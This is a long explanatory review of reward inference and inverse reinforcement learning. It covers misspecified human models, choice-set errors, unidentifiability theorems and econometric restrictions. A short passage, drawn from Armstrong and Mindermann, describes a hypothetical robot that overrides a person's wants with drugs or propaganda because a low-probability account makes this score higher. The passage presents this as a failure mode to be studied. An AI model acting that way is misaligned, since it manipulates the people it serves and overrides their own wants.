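The usefulness of this guarantee depends on c. For a choice between a bus and a tram with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all the rewards the observer considers, where p is the probability of taking the bus. If p stays between 27% and 73%, the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If p can reach 99%, the multiplier is about 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people whose choices are almost certain, a case that also caused trouble for STARC.

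The assumption can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They leave open how often real behaviour breaks the assumption, and warn that someone who relies on the guarantee when it doesn't hold could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

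They also derive upper bounds on the divergence caused by particular errors, including a wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 3.6. A model that far off could typically give the person's actions about a fortieth of their real probability. The error provably disappears as the two factors converge, but the bound is too loose to reassure a designer whose estimate is off by 0.01.

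### Grids, landers and ten people

The experiments were more encouraging than the formulas. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and others were too impatient. The observer assumed they had neither fault and tried to infer the value of the goal. Small errors in its human model led to small errors in its estimate, which grew gradually as the model became less accurate.

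The result was similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly their engines accelerated the craft or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer modeled the human as a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and the imitation network, and it located the pad more accurately as the network's weight in the mixture increased.

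This test makes it easier to find that better human models improve reward learning, because adding weight to the imitation network moves the model directly towards the behaviour it has to explain. A researcher who improves a model by hand may fix one error and introduce another. Hong and colleagues conclude that reward learning improves as human models improve, but their theorem shows only that an upper bound on the error falls. The error itself could still rise below that bound, so the theorem is compatible with Milli and Dragan's finding that a model that predicted people better was worse at inferring their rewards.

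### Can both be right?

The theorems don't contradict each other, and the example of the woman leaving work shows most of the reasons why. When only the value of the dinner was unknown, assuming the wrong discount factor made the inferred value somewhat wrong, and a better assumption reduced the error. When the value of the walk was also unknown, the inferred preference could be the reverse of her real one. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and each of their experiments had one unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, and object that the assumption of a unique best fit fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues' setting is more realistic for a robot that has to find out where someone wants a box put down, while Skalse and Abate's is more realistic for an assistant that knows little about what a person cares about.

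The two groups also disagree about what counts as a large error. If a woman prefers coffee to tea by 0.01 and the observer thinks she prefers tea by 0.01, the difference in parameters is tiny, but STARC gives the largest possible distance. Both measures are reasonable, because she loses almost nothing per cup, even though that is the most she could have lost on that choice.

A human model also fails Skalse and Abate's test if it does badly in a single case, while Hong and colleagues average over data sets. The bad case can be extreme. If the observer of the woman leaving work had assumed a discount factor of 0.71 instead of the true 0.7, the dinner would have to be worth less than −100 for the error to reverse her preference. If rewards could be no larger than 10 in size, the error of 0.01 could reverse only preferences weaker than 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible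 rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They also suggest that a learner that favours simple rewards could do well with high probability if people's real rewards tend to be simple.

Hong and colleagues don't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. They measure the error in the reward's parameters because a small error can cause a large loss in some environments, and nobody can bound that loss without knowing where the robot will act. A designer who accepts their assumptions still has to ask whether the environment where the robot will work resembles the one where it learned.

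### Options she never considered

An observer can have the right model of how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, without noticing a cheaper, plainer packet that holds more peanuts. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts, and each further purchase makes it more confident. If it knew that she had seen only one packet, it would learn nothing from her choice.

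Freedman and colleagues tested errors like this in simulated grids with lava. A simulated person chose the best path from her own list of options, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list. The table gives the average regret relative to a robot that knew her real options, so a negative number means the mistake helped on average. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

| Could she choose the best path on either list? | Robot's list compared with hers | Average regret |
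|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some paths missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No, only the robot's list had it | Too long | 0.23 |
| No, only the robot's list had it | Some paths missing, others added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The averages in the first three rows are also close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the robot is as likely to have the longer list as the shorter one. This is because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. The gains and losses need not cancel if the designer always errs in the same direction.

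The last row is bad because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst about 25. In one case, the person chose between two long paths that both crossed a lot of lava, and she picked the one with slightly less. The robot's list of her options included this path but not the other, and everything else on the list was shorter and safer. The robot therefore inferred that she preferred long paths through lava. An error in β changes only how strongly each choice counts, but this error in the list led the robot to the opposite of the right conclusion.

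Ordinary habits of thought can produce milder versions. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people may do when they hear the word "goal". The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but the robot assumed she had considered and rejected it. Its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards long lists. If the robot's list includes everything the person could have chosen, and she had at least two options, then the list includes something worse than what she picked, so the robot can't conclude that she chose the worst. But the shopper had only one option. The robot's list included that option and a better one, and the robot still learned the reverse of her tastes.

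A robot can recognise its error when the person chooses something that isn't on its list, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then revert to a safe default behaviour. The robot can't detect its error this way in the peanut example, because both packets were on its list. For cases like this, they propose that the robot look for choices that seem unrealistic and check its list with the person. In the shop, it would ask her whether she saw the plain packet.

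## Why does a diverse prior not settle which model is right?

A designer who doesn't know how a person chooses can use a prior that includes every plausible human model, paired with every plausible reward function, and then update it on the person's behaviour. This can help, as it did for the observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting when Alice put off her paper. But inference from behaviour is unreliable if the prior leaves out the true pair, and it can't distinguish between pairs that predict the same behaviour. There may also be no true reward function to find.

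### When the true account is missing

Suppose a woman dislikes apples, but out of habit she takes one from the bowl on 70% of mornings and an orange on the rest. The robot that shops for her considers two models. In the first, she likes apples and takes one 90% of the time. In the second, she dislikes them and takes one 40% of the time. Both models are wrong about how often she takes an apple, but the second is right that she dislikes them.

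Each apple she takes multiplies the odds that she likes apples by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each orange divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the odds start even and she takes 700 apples and 300 oranges in 1,000 mornings, they become 2.25⁷⁰⁰/6³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³ to 1 that she likes apples.

This number follows from the KL divergence in the last section. Her behaviour has a divergence of 0.154 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the account on which she likes apples, and 0.184 nats from the other. The log odds therefore grow by an average of 0.030 per choice, or 30 after 1,000 choices, which gives odds of e³⁰, about 10¹³. In the long run, a Bayesian observer whose prior excludes the truth becomes certain of whichever account has the smallest divergence.

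The account with the smallest divergence can easily be wrong about her taste. Here the robot favours the view that she dislikes apples if she takes them on fewer than about 69% of mornings, and the view that she likes them if she takes them more often. If her habit led her to take apples on 68% of mornings, 1,000 typical mornings would give the robot odds of about 3 billion to 1 that she dislikes them. With a true rate of 70%, there is about a one in five chance that she takes fewer than 689 apples in 1,000 mornings, and the robot then correctly favours dislike. After 10,000 mornings the chance that it favours the right taste is below 1%, so more data makes the robot more likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

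The same thing happens in more general settings. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a learner that assumes maximum causal entropy and a reward built from a fixed list of features. They call the problem misspecified if no such reward produces the expert's behaviour. They prove that even then, the learned reward approaches the best-fitting one, with a weighted squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. The best-fitting reward is the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the expert's behaviour, so the guarantee is much more useful to a designer who wants to imitate the expert than to one who wants to know the expert's goals.

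A designer can catch this kind of error. If the person took apples 90% of the time, the expected count over 1,000 mornings would be 900, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a count of 700 is 21 standard deviations too low. Bayes' theorem doesn't include this check, because it only compares the accounts on the list with one another.

Suppose the designer adds the true account, "dislikes apples, takes one 70% of the time from habit". Even if the robot starts with odds of a million to one against it, after about 90 typical mornings it becomes more probable than "likes apples, takes one 90% of the time". But a designer who adds accounts this freely would probably also add one on which she likes apples and takes an orange 30% of the time for variety, which fits her choices as well as the true account does.

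### When rival accounts fit equally well

Suppose the prior now contains three model-reward pairs, and under each of them she takes an apple on 70% of mornings:

| Account | Probability before any data | After 1,000 mornings | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes apples and sometimes wants a change | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| She dislikes apples and tends to choose what she dislikes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
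| She doesn't care and has a habit | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Let L be the probability of her actual choices, which is the same under all three accounts. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she likes apples is then

0.90 L / (0.90 L + 0.02 L + 0.08 L) = 0.90

L cancels from the odds whatever she does, so the odds between liking apples and choosing perversely stay at 45 to 1, and the odds between liking apples and having a habit stay at 11.25 to 1.

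This can be hard to notice because the robot may still seem to be learning. Say that the prior also gives a probability of one half to an account on which she picks at random, and halves the probabilities of the other three. She takes 700 apples in 1,000 mornings, which all but eliminates random picking, and the probability that she likes apples rises from 45% to 90%. The robot has learned that her choices aren't random, but nothing about whether she likes apples, dislikes them or merely has a habit. The ratios between those three probabilities are still the ones the designer chose.

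Enough data will overwhelm a prior, as statisticians often point out in defending priors, but only when the hypotheses predict different data. Suppose one designer starts with 90% on the account that she likes apples, another starts with 30%, and each divides the rest between the perverse and habitual accounts. They will never agree, however long they watch her, because all three accounts predict the same behavior.

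Few people would object to a low prior on the hypothesis that a person chooses perversely. But the same arithmetic applies to Bob, the smoker who would refuse a perfect treatment. If "he values smoking" and "he is addicted and in denial" predict the same actions, then observing Bob doesn't change the robot's odds between them, and its final odds are those its designer chose.

The problem also affects the votes used to train language models. Xing points out that if annotators favour certain formats by a fixed amount, the standard reward model can fit their votes exactly. Suppose a plain answer is worth 2 and a neatly formatted one is worth 1, but the formatting adds 1.5 to its appeal. The votes then match those for answers worth 2 and 2.5, and contain no preference cycles that might reveal the bias. Without further restrictions, neither a richer model, a prior nor more votes can recover the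 true rewards.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without assumptions about the human model, there is no limit to how many rivals a reward function can have. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so watching her would reveal nothing more.

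Their first theorem has two parts. For any policy and any reward function, some human model produces that policy from that reward function. And for any policy a given human model can produce, some reward function makes the model produce it. The first part holds because one possible human model returns the person's actual policy whatever the reward is, so it reproduces her behaviour whether she loves apples, hates them or doesn't care about them. Her behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function, and it rules out only the human models that could never produce it.

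In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given a reward is an average over human models:

P(behaviour | reward) = Σ P(behaviour | reward, model) × P(model)

We can't calculate the average without the last term, and we can't infer that term from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that, without an extra assumption, no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

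They also consider a robot that tries to limit the damage by choosing a cautious policy. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for robots with corrupted reward signals, that every policy has some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. The same holds here. Suppose a robot must buy an apple or an orange, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the woman. The largest possible regret is 2, when the robot buys a fruit worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it buys the apple with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if she has the strongest possible preference for oranges and 2(1 − q) if she has the strongest possible preference for apples. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly 1, so no other plan has a lower worst case.

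This is a bound on the worst case, and it doesn't imply that a large regret is likely. It holds because the robot can't exclude the reverse of any reward function it considers.

Giving strange accounts a low probability isn't always enough protection either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a robot that can leave a rational person alone or override her choices, for instance with drugs or propaganda, so that she pursues a different reward function that the robot picks. On the sensible account, her wants stay the same even when the robot overrides her choices. On the strange account, as in *Heroin model*, she wants whatever she pursues in each condition.

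Suppose her life has 100 steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and leaving her alone is worth 40 on both accounts. The robot can instead override her by picking a reward that is easy to satisfy perfectly. This is worth 100 on the strange account and 39.5 by her original wants. If the robot gives the strange account a probability of 2%, overriding her has an expected value of 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 39.5, or about 40.7, so it overrides her. Both accounts predict the same behaviour from her in both conditions, so nothing she does can reduce the 2%.

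### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Results like that first theorem are common in the study of learning, where they are known as "no free lunch" theorems. In principle, any future is compatible with any past, so a learner with no assumptions can't predict anything. The usual solution is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. The human model that ignores the reward seems like the kind of contrived hypothesis that Occam's razor should rule out.

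Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a diverse prior does not settle which model is right. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They construct three degenerate pairs that each reproduce the person's policy exactly.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every action is worth 0 | She follows her policy whatever the reward | It can neither help nor harm her |
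| To do what she does, with a reward of 1 for the action her policy picks and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
| To avoid what she does, with a reward of −1 for the action her policy picks and 0 for any other | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is a mistake |

All three pairs are short to write down once the policy is available. Suppose the simplest pair that fits her behaviour takes a program of a million bits. Running its human model on its reward gives her policy. If another 200 bits are enough to turn the policy into any row of the table, each of the three pairs needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the addition is small in any programming language where a few basic operations, such as finding the action with the highest reward, take few bits to write.

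They also prove that if a pair fits the behavior, reversing both its reward and its choice rule gives another pair that fits and has about the same length. The woman who always takes the fruit she likes least is an example. A program with a table of costs and a rule that picks the lowest can be as short as one with a table of rewards and a rule that picks the highest.

These proofs don't establish that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair. A simplicity prior typically halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so if the reasonable pair happened to be the simplest, a rival that needed 200 more bits would start 2²⁰⁰ times less likely. To conclude that the razor picks a bad pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be well above the minimum length. They call this a conjecture and support it with three arguments:

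- Human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible.
- People's judgements about rationality vary, so a reasonable pair has to include choices that the policy doesn't determine. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was the rational one, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
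- Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the point about extra information as the inequality H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, R the reward, p the human model and π the policy. Many pairs (R, p) produce the same policy, so learning the pair reveals the policy and additional information.

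Critics have replied that the pair's extra information doesn't make it longer than the simplest program for the policy. For example, a table of what a thermostat does at every temperature is long, while "aim for 20 degrees and heat if it is colder" is short and includes a goal. Perhaps the shortest program for human behaviour also contains something that people would recognise as goals and faults. The critics add that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find physical laws, which scientists still trust it to do. The history of the universe could come from simple laws and a starting state, or from a law that does nothing and a starting state that lists everything that will ever happen.

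A defender of the conjecture can answer that physics probably does follow simple laws, while nobody knows whether a brain has separate parts for wanting and planning. That seems right, but it only gives a reason to doubt that the reasonable pair is simple and doesn't prove the conjecture. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest of all, its reversal would be nearly as short, and details of the programming language would determine which of the two was slightly shorter.

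### Three objections

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion depends on the language used to measure complexity. It is false in a language designed so that the program "0" outputs the reasonable pair and everything else takes a very long program. Any two languages agree on complexity up to a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann require the basic operations to have low complexity, by a standard they leave to intuition, and say that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. This dependence on language weakens the mathematical result, but it is less useful to designers as a way around the problem, because someone who builds a language around the reasonable pair must already know which pair is reasonable and is building that judgement into the language.

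A related suggestion is to change how simplicity is measured. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs about as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help, since a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible, and limiting the human model alone fails for the same reason. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the table's three pairs. But a degenerate pair could still meet this requirement if it divided all situations into two sets and used a different degenerate pair in each, shifting complexity between reward and model as needed.

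Assuming that the observer knows the whole policy makes the result stronger, because a robot with less data has at least as many pairs to choose from. No real robot will ever know what a person would do in every possible situation. The assumption also limits the evidence to behaviour, because a policy describes what the person would do and not how her brain arrives at it. Evidence about that process might distinguish between pairs that fit the policy equally well, which is one of the options in the next section.

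The most natural objection is that people infer each other's wants all the time. A guest who sees the woman grimace while eating an apple will guess that she dislikes it, and most other guests will agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people couldn't have learned them from observation alone. People's success at inferring wants is therefore good evidence that some set of assumptions works, at least among people who share them, but it doesn't show that behaviour was enough. The guests' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they would agree just as readily if they shared a false assumption.

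Later researchers have accepted the main result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats it as established that many pairs of reward function and human model can explain the same behaviour, and that a preference for simplicity doesn't generally recover the true pair unless the researcher assumes the right human model.

### Scaling and shaping

IRL researchers knew long before 2018 that rewards can be unidentifiable, but the older kinds of unidentifiability do less harm. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate representational ambiguity from experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which they call superficial in some ways, covers constant and rescaled rewards. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has seen the person in too few environments, as with the commuter whose direct line had never closed.

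Shaping is another old ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, add it to the reward for every action in that state, and subtract the discounted average of Φ in the next state:

new reward(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × average of Φ(s′)

For the woman leaving work, the walk to the shop is worth 0 and dinner is worth 10, so with γ = 0.7 the shop route is worth 7. If Φ is −10 at the shop and 0 everywhere else, the walk becomes worth 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the dinner becomes worth 10 − 10 = 0. The shop route is still worth 7, so she makes each choice as often as before, but she now appears to like the walk and not care about the dinner.

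Kang presents a theorem, which economists proved in 2002, that limits this ambiguity. If the person follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor, then two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by shaping. Economists usually remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming a value, typically zero, for the reward of one action in every state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine. Given these assumed rewards, the person's choice frequencies determine all the others.

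Kang calls this a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. The normalisation can still matter if the environment changes. If the designer sets the value of the dinner to 0, the observer will infer that the walk is worth 7 and see no point in having dinner delivered to her home. Watching how she responds to a delivery service would reveal the mistake.

| Ambiguity | Do the tied rewards agree on what is best for her? | Would watching her in other environments help? |
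|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Always | No, but nothing needs fixing |
| Shaping | Yes, until the environment changes | Yes, if the transitions differ enough |
| Unknown human model | No, and some are complete opposites | Not in general |

The scaling and shaping ambiguities arise even when the observer knows the human model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use "feasible set" for all the rewards that are equally plausible given the evidence. If the human model is known, the rewards in this set all lead to the same underlying pattern of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that the set contains every reward function when the human model is completely unknown.

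### Knowing everything she would do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued against Armstrong in the 2016 exchange about manipulation, reached a similar conclusion without theorems. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every difficulty about data and computing, but he thinks it is still wide open.

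Christiano's argument depends on what the assistant is for. A good prediction of an expert's behaviour is enough if the assistant only has to match the expert, but if it has to do better, the designer also needs a rule for which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to treat as errors. An assistant that perfectly imitates a driver who brakes too late will also brake too late. To do better than the driver, it needs an account of her mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

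Training can't supply this account in the usual way, by making the model more accurate, because an accurate prediction that she brakes late doesn't show whether she meant to. Christiano doubts that writing down all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising might well be reproductive success, which we wouldn't want an assistant to maximise. He also thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question isn't well defined than to answer it.

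Christiano does not prove that no solution exists, and the lack of one when he wrote is only weak evidence. He also regards goal inference as promising in general, and accepts that it works well enough in narrow tasks, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. The Minecraft building assistant, whose designers had the house plans, fits this description. His doubts concern tasks like designing a city or running a company, where nobody has a plan to check against.

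### What if she has no reward function?

Everything so far assumes that the woman has a true reward function, even if the robot can't find it. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) denies this. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them all. A reward function assigns every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes or makes them exactly equal. If Berlin is right, some pairs of outcomes are neither ranked nor exactly equal, and the function that CIRL robots try to estimate doesn't exist.

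Suppose the woman has two job offers. One would let her live near her ill father, and the other is work she has always wanted to do. She can't say that either is better. The second employer then adds £500 a year, and she still can't say. If the jobs had been exactly equal to her, the extra money should have made her prefer the second. An observer using the Boltzmann model would treat her hesitation as a sign that the jobs are worth nearly the same to her, and a robot acting on this might later swap one for the other to gain a trivial benefit.

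A CIRL robot can be uncertain about which reward function the woman has. As Spizzirri points out, it can't be uncertain about whether she has one, because its prior covers only reward functions. If she has none, the truth is again missing from the prior, and the earlier check might not catch it. When the prior excluded her apple habit, bad predictions revealed the error. But if the prior includes enough human models, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem guarantees that some pair of human model and reward function will fit whatever she does, even if she isn't acting on a reward function.

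The simplest reply is that an assistant doesn't need the reward function to be real. A single number for each outcome can be a useful approximation, much as a flat map is useful for crossing a city. Christiano's version of the problem accepts any reasonable approximation, whether or not it is a reward function. Spizzirri partly agrees that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The objection concerns autonomous systems that change the world in which people formed their values.

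Designers could also replace the single function with a set of functions, and count one outcome as better than another only if every function ranks it higher. The woman's set could include one function that puts her father first and another that puts her work first, and £500 would not change either ranking. Spizzirri accepts that this describes human values better, but objects that the robot must eventually act. It then has to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody can answer a question about every decision.

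This last objection seems too strong, because the robot would have to ask only when the functions disagree. Every function in the set would probably favour the cheaper of two identical train tickets. For a difficult choice like the job offers, the woman has no ranking to consult either, but she still has to choose, and the robot can leave the decision to her without a common scale. How often the functions would disagree is an empirical question, and probably depends on how much of her life the robot manages.

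The objection also rests on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed. Someone who thinks that all values are comparable will see the woman's hesitation as ignorance of her own preferences. Her choices can't settle that dispute, since she could act the same way whether she has no ranking or has one she can't work out.

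## What can reduce the ambiguity, and how should an assistant act while it lasts?

To choose between accounts that predict the same behaviour, a designer needs either an assumption about people or evidence that ordinary behaviour doesn't provide. Meanwhile the assistant has to act, and some of its decisions may depend on questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Two ways to play the same hand

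Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few normative assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. They sketch one approach with a poker player, also called Alice, who has three kings and two tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the player with the better cards.

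Perhaps she wants the money and expects to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and expects to lose because she has taken his confidence as a sign of strong cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

Suppose Alice is an algorithm and the observer can read her code. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer can tell from the code, but not from her action, whether she is trying to win or lose.

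This works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what they seem to mean. A programmer could rename "chance of winning" as "chance of losing" without changing how Alice plays, and a reader who trusted the names would get her wishes backwards. With a human Alice, the observer would have to know which patterns in her brain stand for the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. They add that we could usually tell what a human Alice wants by watching other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, but only because we already make many normative assumptions about other people.

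The person herself could supply such assumptions by saying which of her choices were mistakes. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they fail to see some of their own biases. A designer who relies on her judgement still has to decide which of her answers to use.

A designer could also get a principled human model by treating apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking power in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which implies that a couple who happily decide not to have children have made a serious error.

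### What economists hold fixed

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, usually by fixing some of the unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of IRL. Suppose a person's world has ten states with three actions in each. Her policy contains 20 free numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Explaining that policy involves 301 unknowns: 30 rewards, 270 numbers for what she expects each action to lead to, and a discount factor. The 20 numbers in her policy can't determine all of these without restrictions.

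Economists begin by assuming that a person chooses optimally, given private shocks that follow a known distribution. They can then infer the difference in value to her between two actions from the ratio of how often she takes them. This assumption rules out, before any data are collected, anyone who systematically chooses what she values less.

The next restriction is rational expectations, the assumption that her beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate her beliefs from records of what happened. Suppose that a tram is worth 8 to her, a punctual bus 10 and a late bus 0. She believes that the bus is punctual 90% of the time, so she values it at 9 and usually takes it. In fact it is punctual 70% of the time. An observer that assumes rational expectations takes her probability to be 0.7, so to explain the value of 9 it infers that a punctual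 bus is worth 12.9 to her. An assistant with this estimate will keep booking the bus, which is really worth 7 to her on average, although the tram is worth 8.

If the rewards are known, the observer can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could estimate how players thought the direction of their serve affected their chances of winning. This method assumes that the players want only to win the game, which is a safer assumption in professional tennis than in most other settings.

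Economists also fix the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit behaviour perfectly and still give false predictions. They point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its frequency always fits the behaviour.

The woman leaving work goes straight home on 73% of evenings and goes to the shop for dinner on 27%. The logarithms of these frequencies give rewards of −0.31 for going home and −1.31 for walking to the shop, and no reward for the dinner. These rewards reproduce her choices exactly. But if the shop stops selling dinners, they predict that she will still walk there on 27% of evenings. Under her real rewards, she would walk there about once in 3,000 evenings.

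Watching people with different planning horizons can also help. Suppose that the woman's discount factor is 0.7 and that a colleague with the same tastes has one of 0.9. Going straight home is worth 8 to each of them. The woman's choices show that the shop route is worth 7 to her, and the colleague, who goes to the shop on 73% of evenings, must value it at 9. The observer therefore has two equations:

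walk + 0.7 × dinner = 7

walk + 0.9 × dinner = 9

Their only solution is 0 for the walk and 10 for the dinner, so the observer no longer has to guess how the value divides between them. The observer in this example knew both discount factors. Rawat and Rust report a 2024 result that experts with different planning horizons can reveal the discount factors as well as the rewards.

This inference depends on the two people wanting the same things. If the colleague were just as impatient as the woman but valued the dinner at 12.9, the colleague would still make the same choices, and the observer would mistake a difference in taste for a difference in patience.

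Economists accept these restrictions so they can predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past data alone couldn't show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a model that inferred what car buyers wanted and predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

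Some predictions don't need every restriction. If a faster train made going straight home worth 9 to the woman, she would go to the shop on 12% of evenings, no matter how the shop route's value of 7 is divided between the walk and the dinner. An assistant could check whether all the rewards compatible with its evidence lead to the same answer to a question before it looks for more evidence.

### Making things go wrong on purpose

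An observer that can change the situation may learn more than one that only watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study users who repeatedly choose among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. Suppose the options are two cafés and success means a good lunch. After each lunch, the user updates her beliefs about that café. To choose where to eat next, she draws a random guess about each café's success rate from her beliefs and goes to the café with the higher guess. Under this rule, known as Thompson sampling, she explores when she is unsure and explores less as she learns. The observer sees which café she chooses but not how the lunches turn out.

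In their model, a biased user misperceives some results. If her bias is static, she perceives a good lunch as good with probability u and a bad one as good with probability v, whatever she already believes. A café with a true success rate μ then seems to have the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, a café that is good 80% of the time seems good 76% of the time, and one that is good 30% of the time seems good 41% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user chooses with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased user whose cafés really are good 76% and 41% of the time, so no amount of watching can distinguish the two.

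In this example, the better café still seems good more often despite the bias, but the theorem doesn't require that. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.9, the better café seems good 34% of the time and the worse one 69%. The user will come to favour the worse café, and an assistant that sees only her choices will have no reason to suggest the better one.

The researchers also trained classifiers on up to 800 choices per simulated user, and none identified the biased users better than chance. These results depend on the observer not knowing how the lunches turned out. In the same simulations, an observer who saw the real outcomes could identify the biased users. Biechy and colleagues exclude this information because assistants often lack it, and because an assistant that relies on the user's own reports may reinforce her bias. But an assistant that books trains can look up which ones ran late, so the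 theorem is less of a concern for it.

Their positive result concerns confirmation bias, which depends on the user's beliefs. The more confident a biased user is that a café is good, the more likely she is to perceive a bad lunch there as good. To detect this bias, the observer makes one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. They prove that if the biased user's initial confidence and bias are strong enough, a finite number of forced failures lets the observer distinguish her from an unbiased user by her next choice, with arbitrarily small error.

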